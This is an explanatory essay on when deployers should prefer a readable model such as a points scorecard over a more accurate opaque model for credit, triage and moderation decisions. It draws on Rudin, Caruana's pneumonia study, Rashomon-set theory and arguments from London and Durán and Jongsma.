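# When to choose a weaker but inspectable model for ethically loaded decisions

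## Inspectable models, opaque models and ethically loaded decisions

Banks, hospitals and online platforms use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, which patient a doctor sees first and which posts come down. A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a new case into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will stop paying. Some of these rules are short enough to fit on an index card, while others, which predict better on some tasks, combine thousands of steps that nobody can take in as a whole. The deployer (the organisation that uses a model on people, whether or not it built it) can often choose between the two kinds. When the readable model predicts less well, the deployer must either accept more mistakes or make decisions about people with a rule that nobody can check line by line.

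### One applicant, two models

In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) built a five-line points scorecard from Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The card estimates the probability that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. One invented applicant is 45, uses 62% of her credit-card limits, has nine open accounts and loans, including one mortgage, and once paid a bill more than a month late.

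| Line | Rule | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −2 if 52 or older | 45 | 0 |
| Share of card limits in use | 10 × the share, capped at 1.5 and rounded to one decimal | 0.62, so 0.6 | 6 |
| Open credit lines and loans | +1 if 8 or more | 9 | 1 |
| Real-estate loans | −1 if any | 1 | −1 |
| Earlier payments 30 or more days late | +9 if any | 1 | 9 |
| Total | | | 15 |

A second table converts the total into a risk: 2.8% for 9 points or fewer, 14.0% for 10 to 14, 26.8% for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90.0% for 25 or more. With 15 points, the applicant has a risk of 26.8%. A lender that accepts risks of up to 10% would flag her and anyone else with 10 points or more. She can also see that the late payment accounts for 9 of her 15 points, and that clearing her cards would bring her down to 9 points and a risk of 2.8%, below the lender's limit.

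Chi and Birbil compared their scorecards with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds ensembles of decision trees. Their ensemble had a hundred trees, though several hundred is common. Each tree sorts applicants by up to four yes-or-no questions (is the share of credit in use above 0.5? is she under 40?) and assigns a small positive or negative number. The program fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, then adds up all the numbers and converts the sum into a probability. Scoring one applicant takes up to 400 questions. Each step is simple, but her card balance may appear in dozens of trees, combined with different questions each time, so it doesn't add or subtract a fixed number of points. The lender could rerun the program with her card balance set to zero, but that would show only how this change affects her result and wouldn't give the lender a general rule to check.

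### What makes a model inspectable or opaque

An inspectable model is one whose complete decision logic a competent person can read and check. Scorecards and short decision trees qualify. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who prefers the word "interpretable", doubts that one definition can serve every field. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she describes such models as constrained in form so that they are useful to someone or fit what experts know about the domain. She adds that for tabular data, a small number of terms is often a good measure of interpretability, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

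In *FasterRisk* (2022), Liu, Zhong and colleagues trace scorecards back at least to the sociologist Burgess, who gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to estimate their chances on parole. They count the Apgar score for newborns, from 1952, among the best known. Experts used to set the points by judgement. The usual method now, according to *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021), is to sort each input into bands, fit a linear model to the banded data and turn its coefficients into points.

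A scorecard is the simplest kind of additive model, which adds up one readable curve per input and sometimes terms for a few pairs of inputs. The common modern form is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), one of the sixteen inspectable methods that Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. An EBM can fit a smooth or jagged curve for age where the scorecard has a single step at 52. It takes longer to read, but a reader can study the curves one at a time because, apart from the listed pairs, no input changes the effect of another. This also limits what additive models can learn. The scorecard above deducts nine points for a late payment whether the borrower is 25 or 70. If lateness means something different at those ages, the scorecard will miss the difference, but an ensemble of trees may detect it.

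An opaque model is one whose logic people cannot follow, and Rudin distinguishes two reasons for that. The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, as with large tree ensembles, neural networks and the language models built from them, or its owner may keep it secret. If the lender kept the five-line scorecard secret and told the applicant only that she had failed, it would be as opaque to her as the hundred trees.

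Germany's credit bureau SCHUFA is an example of opacity through secrecy. It says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). The Hamburg consumer advice centre (vzhh) writes that hardly anyone knows exactly how credit bureaus calculate their scores. In March 2026, Fiedler reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that SCHUFA was replacing its basic score with one that consumers can work out for themselves. According to the personal-finance site Biallo (2026), the new score assigns points for each of twelve criteria, which makes it a scorecard in the sense used here. Publishing a scoring method in this way can end secrecy but does little about complexity. A lender that published its hundred trees would give the applicant up to 1,500 questions and 1,600 end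 values, and she would understand the decision no better.

People who cannot read a complex model directly usually rely on a post hoc explanation, a simplified account of the model's output produced by a second method. SHAP, a well-known method, divides the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, so the applicant might learn that her late payment "contributed" eleven percentage points. Billa and colleagues stress that such accounts are approximations, whereas an inspectable model is its own exact explanation. A second model can closely match the first one's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin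 replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

### Who inspects, and for what

Developers read a model to find errors before they do damage, such as a jump in a curve that matches no real change, or a code for missing data that the program has treated as a number. Debugging is the most common use even for post hoc explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues in which organisations often used explanations for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users.

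An overseer, such as a regulator or an internal risk team, reads an inspectable model to check it for bias. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) includes a six-line scorecard for predicting credit-card default, and one line in effect adds 2 points for being female. The card predicts default when the total exceeds 10. A man who was late in the two most heavily weighted periods, at 5 points each, scores 10 and is not predicted to default, while a woman with the same record scores 12 and is. Across the training data, the card predicts default for women 4.6 percentage points more often than for men. An overseer could measure that difference from the outputs alone, but reading the card also reveals at least one cause. Reading helps less when the card has no line for sex and another input stands in for it.

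Someone whom a model judges wants grounds to contest the result, and to find them she mostly needs to see her own row of data. The applicant above can show that her true score is 6 if the late payment on her record belongs to someone else. Even if her data are correct, she can challenge the rule by asking why anyone over 52 should get two points' relief. Long questionnaires make contesting harder. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With 130 entries and independent errors, the figure is 73%. For a five-line scorecard it is 5%, and the applicant has a fair chance of spotting the error.

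### Thresholds, errors and AUROC

A model of this kind produces a probability, and somebody has to turn it into a decision by setting a threshold, such as flagging everyone whose estimated risk is at least 20%. A "positive" is a case that has the outcome in question, even if that outcome is bad. When a lender is predicting default, a false positive is a good payer whom it flags and turns away, and a false negative is a defaulter whom it lets through. Lowering the threshold catches more defaulters but also turns away more good payers, and raising it does the reverse.

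Researchers generally compare models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a decision threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accuracy gap is the difference in measured performance between the best inspectable model and the best opaque model on the same task and data. Using the best inspectable model matters because such models can perform very differently. On the Give Me Some Credit data, Chi and Birbil's method produced a four-input scorecard with an AUROC of 0.841, while a scorecard from an older method reached 0.514, barely better than chance. XGBoost reached 0.839, so there was essentially no gap on this test. However, every model received the same coarsened inputs (for instance, any past lateness counted as a single yes or no), which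 may have removed detail that XGBoost could have used.

Suppose now that there is a gap, and that it is 0.02. A lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 would default, and sets the threshold for each model so that it turns away one good payer in ten. That corresponds to an estimated risk of about 20%. If the scores of defaulters and good payers follow bell curves of equal spread, the counts are these:

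| | Inspectable model, AUROC 0.84 | Opaque model, AUROC 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged (true positives) | 550 | 597 |
| Defaulters let through (false negatives) | 450 | 403 |
| Good payers turned away (false positives) | 900 | 900 |
| Good payers accepted (true negatives) | 8,100 | 8,100 |

The weaker model misses 47 more defaulters than the stronger one. If only 100 of the 10,000 were future defaulters, the difference at the same rate of false alarms would be about 5. The threshold matters as much as how common the outcome is. If it is lowered until each model catches 95% of the original 1,000 defaulters, as a hospital might do if the outcome were death, the weaker model raises about 430 more false alarms than the stronger one. If it is raised until each catches only 20%, the difference shrinks to about 30. An AUROC gap alone is therefore a very poor guide to how many people a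 deployer will treat wrongly. The model with the lower AUROC may even perform better around the threshold that the deployer actually uses, which is one reason why Chi and Birbil prefer to judge models by the consequences of decisions.

Setting the threshold also means judging how much different people's losses count. In the measure that Chi and Birbil use, each false positive at a threshold of *p* weighs *p*/(1 − *p*) as much as a true positive, which is a quarter at 20% and a ninth at 10%. A lender that sets its threshold at 10% has therefore decided, knowingly or not, that catching one defaulter is worth turning away nine people who would have repaid.

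### What makes a decision ethically loaded

A decision is ethically loaded when it can seriously harm or wrong a person who did not choose the risk, and when it builds in a value judgement that reasonable people could contest. Many predictions don't meet both conditions. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Laboratories can check its predictions by experiment, and Grote and Buchholz see no difficulty in choosing the most accurate model for now.

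Credit applicants choose to apply, but vzbv notes that credit checks are routine in Germany even for opening a current account or signing a mobile-phone contract, and few adults can do without both. Developers make the value judgement when they choose the prediction target, which is the outcome the model predicts. The target "ninety days late within two years" is an event that costs the lender money. Under this target, a borrower who goes without heating to make every payment counts as a success, and the good that a loan would have done for someone the lender refused isn't measured.

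In medical triage, a false negative can leave a dangerously ill person in the waiting room, while false positives push others down the queue. Developers might train a model to predict death within a month or admission to intensive care. Either target gives a low rank to patients with kidney stones, which are agonising but seldom kill, so choosing it also decides how much pain should count against danger. If the target is based on what staff did for earlier patients, any past neglect also counts as evidence of low need.

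Errors in content moderation either silence a speaker or leave someone exposed to abuse. Moderation models are commonly trained on labels that reviewers gave to earlier posts, so they predict what those reviewers would have called hateful under that platform's rules. Whether a slur counts as hateful when the people it usually targets quote it in protest is a political question, and the reviewers have answered it before training begins.

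### The four positions

Rudin holds that deployers should use an inspectable model by default. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that, for decisions that deeply affect lives, Rudin would forbid an opaque model unless the deployer can prove that no inspectable model comes close to it in accuracy. Opponents hold that people are best served by whichever model makes the fewest harmful mistakes in proper tests, whether or not it can be inspected. A third camp would allow the complex model but add an audit of the one respect in which the deployer's interests and the public's are likely to differ. Others hold that the person judged is owed reasons she can understand and challenge, even if providing them makes the decisions somewhat less accurate.

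These positions differ over values, but much of the disagreement is about facts. Grote and Buchholz note that philosophers and computer scientists often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they know of no proof that it exists, and they argue that in a well-specified setting evidence can settle the choice without appeal to moral values. Following Rudin's rule does little harm in a field where the accuracy gap is close to zero, but where the gap is large it means more loans wrongly refused, lives lost or posts wrongly removed. The case for reading models is weaker if readers miss their faults, as is the case for audits if auditors miss faults that a reader would have caught. Relying on test results assumes that accuracy measured on past cases will hold under distribution shift, when the cases a model meets in use differ from those in its training data.

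## The case for using the inspectable model by default

Much of Rudin's case for inspectable models is that deployers seldom have to give anything up to use them. In her 2018 paper, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She writes that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needs a fully opaque model, despite having worked on many in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. She still held this view in 2026. INFORMS (2026), a society for operations research, reports that she told its April conference that the idea of a trade-off is often wrong, and she defended the same view in August in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026).

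Her argument rests on three premises. Post hoc explanations can misstate how a model works, so adding one to an opaque model doesn't let people check its logic. Opaque models also hide data errors and associations that hold in past records but would cause harm in use. Finally, on structured data (tables of meaningful inputs such as age, income or blood pressure), an equally accurate readable model usually exists. If these premises hold, an opaque model adds risk without any benefit. Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher, reached a similar position through a hospital project in which the readable model really was weaker.

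### Explanations that misstate the model

Rudin writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". If an explanation reproduced everything the original model computes, the deployer could discard the model and use the explanation instead, so any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. In her example, an explanation that agrees with the original for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%. A lender could at least identify those people by comparing the two models' answers. It is harder to detect when the two models give the same answers for different reasons, which Rudin suspects is true of ProPublica's model of COMPAS.

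*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies the point to loans. A lender may tell an applicant that it refused her because of factors A and B when other factors decided it. Or it may tell her, truthfully, that A and B are important, without saying how it used them or whether anything else counted. She cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one, and a company that wants to keep its method secret from competitors has a reason to offer a narrow one.

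Image recognition networks are commonly explained with heat maps, which show the regions of a picture that affected the output but not how the network used them. In an example from Rudin's 2018 paper, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog.

This argument is stronger against some explanations than others. SHAP divides a model's actual prediction among its inputs rather than imitating the model with a simpler one, so its results are harder to call false. They are still incomplete, because an applicant who learns that her late payment contributed eleven percentage points doesn't learn the rule that produced that number. A model may predict well on new cases even when explanations of it are poor, so Rudin goes too far in reasoning that if people can't trust the explanation, they can't trust the model either. But a deployer can't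 verify a model's logic by reading an explanation of it, and test results are no substitute when the test data contain the same fault as the training data.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which this happened. Several institutions were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple additive model in which every curve is a straight line, reached 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression because they judged the network too risky for real patients.

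The warning had come from another readable method, a program that learns if-then rules. On one of the project's datasets, it had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The planned model was supposed to help decide who got care in the first place, but the records showed how asthmatics fared after aggressive care, so the model would have marked them as safe to send home.

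Testing the network on held-out records would not have exposed the problem. The held-out patients had received the same care, so a model that had learned the asthma pattern would have scored better than one that hadn't. In a talk, Caruana (2017) argued that a model with a test AUROC of 0.95 isn't safe for a hospital to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

The team assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew it could fix that by retraining the network without asthmatics, removing the asthma input or relabelling the asthmatics as deaths. It rejected the network because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to recommend against admitting them. The logistic regression had the asthma fault too, but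 the team could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

By 2015, Caruana and colleagues had a better readable model, a forerunner of the EBM. They trained it on another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and 46 inputs. The AUROCs on the test patients were as follows:

| Model | Can a person read it? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
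| Random forest (an ensemble of trees) | No | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosted ensemble) | No | 0.849 |
| Additive model, one curve per input | Yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of inputs | Yes | 0.858 |

The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model recovered most of that lead. The much larger gap between 0.86 and 0.77 comes from the other dataset, and Caruana and colleagues don't report how an additive model would have done there. Their result shows that a readable model can close a small gap, which is a narrower conclusion than the story seems to support.

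The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, but showed it in one of 56 graphs. Each graph raises or lowers a patient's risk score, and an extra point more than doubles the odds of death. An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Deleting it doesn't bias the predictions overall, because each graph averages zero across the training patients. Removing the asthma column and retraining would be less safe, because the model could relearn part of the pattern from correlated inputs.

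In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably because such patients get care earlier. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when the researchers checked, they found no patients in that range. The records gave a rate of 0 for 91% of patients, apparently including everyone whose pulse was considered normal.

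This is good evidence that opaque models can hide dangerous associations and that a readable model can reveal them. In an interview with Sylvia in *Opening the “Black Box”*, Caruana says that such effects "have been in all models, but no one knew they were there". But a readable model doesn't guarantee that people will notice them. The 1990s team had readable models and still missed the lung-disease and chest-pain effects, which were first recognised in the 2015 analysis. The data also can't supply the right value for asthma, because they include hardly any asthmatics who went without intensive care, so whoever redraws the graph has to rely on medical judgement.

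Rudin's own examples of hidden faults are more mixed. She describes a neural network that relied partly on the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. But its developers noticed this, and Rudin concedes that a post hoc explanation could have revealed it too. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a private company, BreezoMeter, whose model rated dangerously polluted air as good. Outsiders couldn't find out why, but the model was secret, so the case doesn't show that complexity was to blame.

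An inspectable model can also help a team find problems in its data. In work on New York's power grid that began in 2007, Rudin's team had to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the engineers could understand the logistic regression models, they spotted problems in the dataset and false assumptions about how it had arisen. Rudin reports that fixing these improved the predictions significantly, though she gives no figure. Comparing models on a fixed dataset leaves out such gains. However, a team with an opaque model could also have asked the engineers to review the data.

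### Many equally good models

There is a mathematical argument that an accurate, readable model usually exists. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. He still thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the Rashomon effect undermines this view, because if there are enough good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

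Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea exact. Take a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees up to a given depth, and write *L*(*f*) for the error of model *f* on the training data. If *f*\* is the model with the lowest error, the Rashomon set consists of every *f* in *F* for which

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ,

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best model misclassifies 27% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 28% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the share of *F* that falls inside the set.

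Models that predict about equally well can rely on very different inputs. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues compared several such models on loan data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. Scrambling the input for the share of revolving credit in use raised the error measure of a logistic regression by 23%. It made no difference to a two-layer additive model, which predicted at least as well.

If the Rashomon set of a complex class is large, it should contain a simple model, provided that every model in the set is close to some model from a simpler class. Two models are close if their outputs differ by no more than a fixed distance. If a ball with that distance as its radius fits inside the set, the simple model close to the ball's centre must also be in the set. Semenova and colleagues prove that the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of such balls that fit without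 overlapping.

The theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple one nearby, and that a small change in a model's outputs causes only a small change in its error. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues consider the first assumption reasonable for trees, since any boosted ensemble is equivalent to one deeper tree and shallower trees can approximate deep ones. Whether the approximation is close enough depends on the data.

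Semenova and colleagues also work through an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that the best of them does nearly as well as the best complex model. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156, so a smaller Rashomon set requires many more simple models.

A simple model can match an opaque one in accuracy even when a simple explanation of the opaque one fails. This is because the explanation has to copy a particular complicated function, including its arbitrary details, whereas the simple model only has to predict the outcomes equally well and can use a different function to do so.

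### Why noisy outcomes help

Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on things no application form records, such as a later illness or a new job. Researchers call this randomness noise. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues in four steps that noise leads to large Rashomon sets and simple models.

Random noise in outcomes narrows the gap between models' error rates and makes each measured rate more variable. Suppose that two models would be wrong about 10% and 15% of borrowers if chance played no part, and that chance then reverses one outcome in five. Their error rates rise to 26% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. An analyst who accepts any model within four points of the best would now accept both. In a sample of 1,000 borrowers, the standard error of each rate also grows, from about 1 point to about 1.4.

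As a result, performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases, and a flexible model is more likely to fit accidents of the sample. Analysts see this when they test models on held-out data, and they respond by choosing a simpler class. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the noise increased. Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. Each extra level in a tree multiplies the number of possible trees, and most of the added trees are bad. The researchers proved that this share is larger for simpler trees under certain conditions, and they found the same pattern in trees and linear models across 19 datasets.

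"A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise" acknowledges that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, without tight theoretical bounds. A simpler model may also still be unreadable. When the noise experiment was repeated with boosted ensembles, the best number of trees fell, but an ensemble cut from 300 trees to 100 is still opaque. The argument also depends on how much data the deployer has. The term in the paper's error bound that grows with noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. A national credit bureau may therefore be able to detect and use a small advantage of a complex model that would be lost in a regional lender's data.

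### Finding the model

Even with proof that a good simple model exists, the deployer still has to find it. Semenova and colleagues note that their strongest guarantees depend on performance across all future cases, which nobody can measure, and that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. They suggest an easier check, which is to compare several standard methods on the dataset. If the methods perform about equally well, the dataset's Rashomon set may be large, and searching for a readable model is probably worth the effort.

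Computing time is now a minor obstacle. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report that modern programs took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data and 3.15 seconds to find an additive model with 11 inputs. For problems of reasonable size, similar programs can list an entire Rashomon set of small trees or scorecards in minutes. The choice of program matters because CART, a tree-building method from 1984 that many courses still teach, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set. Some accuracy gaps that researchers attribute to readable models may instead be due to old software.

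Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable effort and knowledge of the field to build, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning don't try to build one. Rudin answers that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for a national bank or a hospital chain, but less so for a small charity.

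Rudin, Zhong and colleagues recommend fitting opaque models first to set a target, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. If users find flaws in the resulting model, they can search the Rashomon set for one without them. The theory matters less under this procedure because the deployer tests directly whether a readable model can match the target. The procedure also gives the deployer discretion over which model to use. One program found 1,365 good small trees for the COMPAS data, and an overseer could choose the fairest of them. But equally accurate trees can disagree about individuals, so a defendant might be high risk under one and low risk under another. He could read the chosen tree without learning why the court should prefer it.

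How often the search succeeds also depends on what counts as readable. Rudin accuses Breiman of defining simplicity too narrowly, by counting only linear models and CART trees. She includes additive models and optimised trees that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. Caruana and colleagues accept much larger models. To predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, they built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms. Its AUROC was 0.783, practically the same as that of LogitBoost, but nobody would read all of it. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, and say that often fewer than a hundred matter for a given patient. That may be enough to explain one prediction, but an overseer who reads only the top terms could miss a fault further down.

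Shorter models can be somewhat less accurate. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) describes a method that uses 14 to 28 times fewer components than an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and closes much of the accuracy gap, though the EBM is still significantly more accurate. Even under looser standards, readable models don't always match opaque ones. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports a comparison in which a readable model matched the opaque ones on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets.

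### How far the default reaches

Rudin limits her strongest claims to structured data with noisy outcomes. In her 2025 paper, she writes that extremely complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language processing. She classes these tasks as non-noisy because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Content moderation doesn't fit this division well. Its inputs are text and images, but its labels are noisy because they are judgements on which reviewers can disagree. That noise might favour simpler models, but only if a simple model can perform nearly as well as a good complex one. This is doubtful for sarcasm or coded insults, which no short list of inputs captures.

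For images, Rudin's 2018 paper describes networks her colleagues built that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were derived from. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so they reflect how the network classifies a bird more faithfully than a heat map does. But a neural network still computes how similar two patches are, and a person can't read that step, so the model isn't fully inspectable. Researchers are also working on language models that are interpretable by design, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

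Rudin's concession about performance doesn't justify using neural networks for every image or text task. She told HealthExec's *Prominent tech scholar* that she didn't know why anyone would trust ChatGPT with high-stakes medical decisions, given that its wrong answers sound confident. But in 2024 she and her co-authors accepted using an opaque model where it is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason for the output, or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable one. The last exception could cover much of content moderation.

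Cynthia Rudin's 2018 paper proposes two rules for regulators. The first would ban opaque models where an interpretable one performs equally well. This would be hard to enforce against a deployer that hadn't looked very hard for an interpretable model, since a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. The second, weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try those methods.

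Neither rule covers the case where a deployer has searched properly and a gap remains. Even a small gap can matter. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares XGBoost with a system for allocating donor kidneys that decides 93.5% of cases by readable rules. The system's accuracy was only 0.014 lower, but the average harm from its decisions, weighted by type of error, was 9.1% higher. The pneumonia team accepted a much larger loss of measured performance because it feared faults that nobody had found. The Rashomon argument applies only where the readable model is about as accurate as the opaque one, so it can't show whether that was the right decision.

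## The case for using the most accurate tested model

Opponents of Rudin's view hold that a deployer should test the candidate models and use the one that makes the fewest harmful mistakes, whether or not anyone can read it. They accept a readable model that is equally accurate, but object to choosing one that is known to be worse.

Supporters of using the most accurate model start from the moral premise that every error a better model would have avoided harms someone, however readable the weaker model was. In the earlier comparison of two lending models, the weaker one missed 47 more of the 1,000 defaulters than the stronger one. If the 1,000 were dangerously ill patients instead, a hospital that picked the weaker model would miss 47 more of them. Showing their families exactly how the points added up wouldn't get those patients treated.

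The 47 is a net figure, because the two models won't miss the same patients. The stronger one might catch 137 patients the weaker one misses, and miss 90 the weaker one catches. So the premise also requires the hospital to count every missed patient equally and choose the smaller total. That seems right for triage, where nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. It is more doubtful where the stronger model's errors fall mainly on people who are already badly treated.

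### Testing before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. These prescriptions are justified by evidence that the drugs help. London argues that good evidence that an opaque model works can justify using it in much the same way.

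He adds that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. One trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and the researchers stopped it early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and died at a higher rate. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though their developers had reasons to expect them to work.

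London thinks readable models carry a similar risk because people may mistake the associations they see for causes. The credit applicant can see that clearing her cards would cut her estimated risk from 26.8% to 2.8%, which shows her how the scorecard treats card balances. But neither she nor the lender can tell from this whether paying off a card makes a borrower any safer.

London wants regulators to restrict each model to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Before a hospital adopts a model, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow new patients and measure outcomes that matter to them. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some benefit to patients offsets the extra errors. This would still allow a scorecard if evidence showed that its readability prevents more harm than its errors cause.

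The comparison with drugs sets a standard that many deployed models don't meet. Drugs are supported by trials, and the equivalent trial for a model measures whether patients do better when staff use it. A test on held-out records measures only how well the model predicts what happened to earlier patients. A lender or a platform can usually introduce a new model based on held-out tests alone. London's argument therefore supports an opaque model that has passed a trial much more strongly than one that only has a high AUROC.

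*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points to two other differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. How an algorithm works also depends on people, whereas aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature. The second difference seems to me more important for a deployer, because developers can often choose a model they can read, while chemists couldn't choose a version of aspirin they understood.

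Some faults also come to light in a trial only after they have harmed people. A trial of the pneumonia model could have exposed its error about asthma only if asthmatics it sent home became sicker or died, and with few asthmatics in the trial, the pattern might have looked like chance. London argues that the model correctly predicted who would die under existing care, but that the hospital needed an answer to a different question. He concludes that deployers should check what their data can support. In that project, though, the team discovered the mismatch by reading a rule.

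### Reliability as a reason for trust

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a black box problem at all. She first argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can establish whether a given technical feature provides it. One difficulty, according to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, is that an account of what caused an output doesn't justify it. Krishnan compares such an account to explaining why you gave an answer by describing how your neurons are firing.

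Her second argument is that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. If other methods can achieve those ends, people who insist on interpretability are mistaking one possible solution for the problem.

The first argument has little force against a five-line scorecard. Reading the card doesn't justify deducting nine points for a late payment, but it shows the applicant what the lender has to justify. The second is harder to answer. A lender can check whether its model refuses women more often than men by counting refusals, without reading the model. But counting detects only the problems someone thought to check for, and reading the model can reveal others. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

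If people can't follow how a model works, they need another reason to believe its outputs. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that "computational reliabilism" provides one. On this view, people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imagined system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can't follow the calculation, but they may trust the doses if there is good evidence that the system is reliable.

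Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it;
- the record of earlier successes and failures with similar systems;
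- the judgement of experts in the field.

*Response to our reviewers* (2021) leaves this list open to additions, such as measures of how uncertain a model is about each output.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency isn't enough by itself. A doctor who sees a post hoc explanation needs a reason to believe it is correct, and the algorithm that produced it is itself opaque. Rudin makes a similar objection, but it doesn't apply to a scorecard, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. Durán and Jongsma offer little against inspectable models beyond the suggestion that building them might defeat the purpose of having AI. That would be true only if such models were much less accurate, which has to be measured.

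Durán and Jongsma also don't think a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm estimates that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to keep weighing the options and discussing them with patients.

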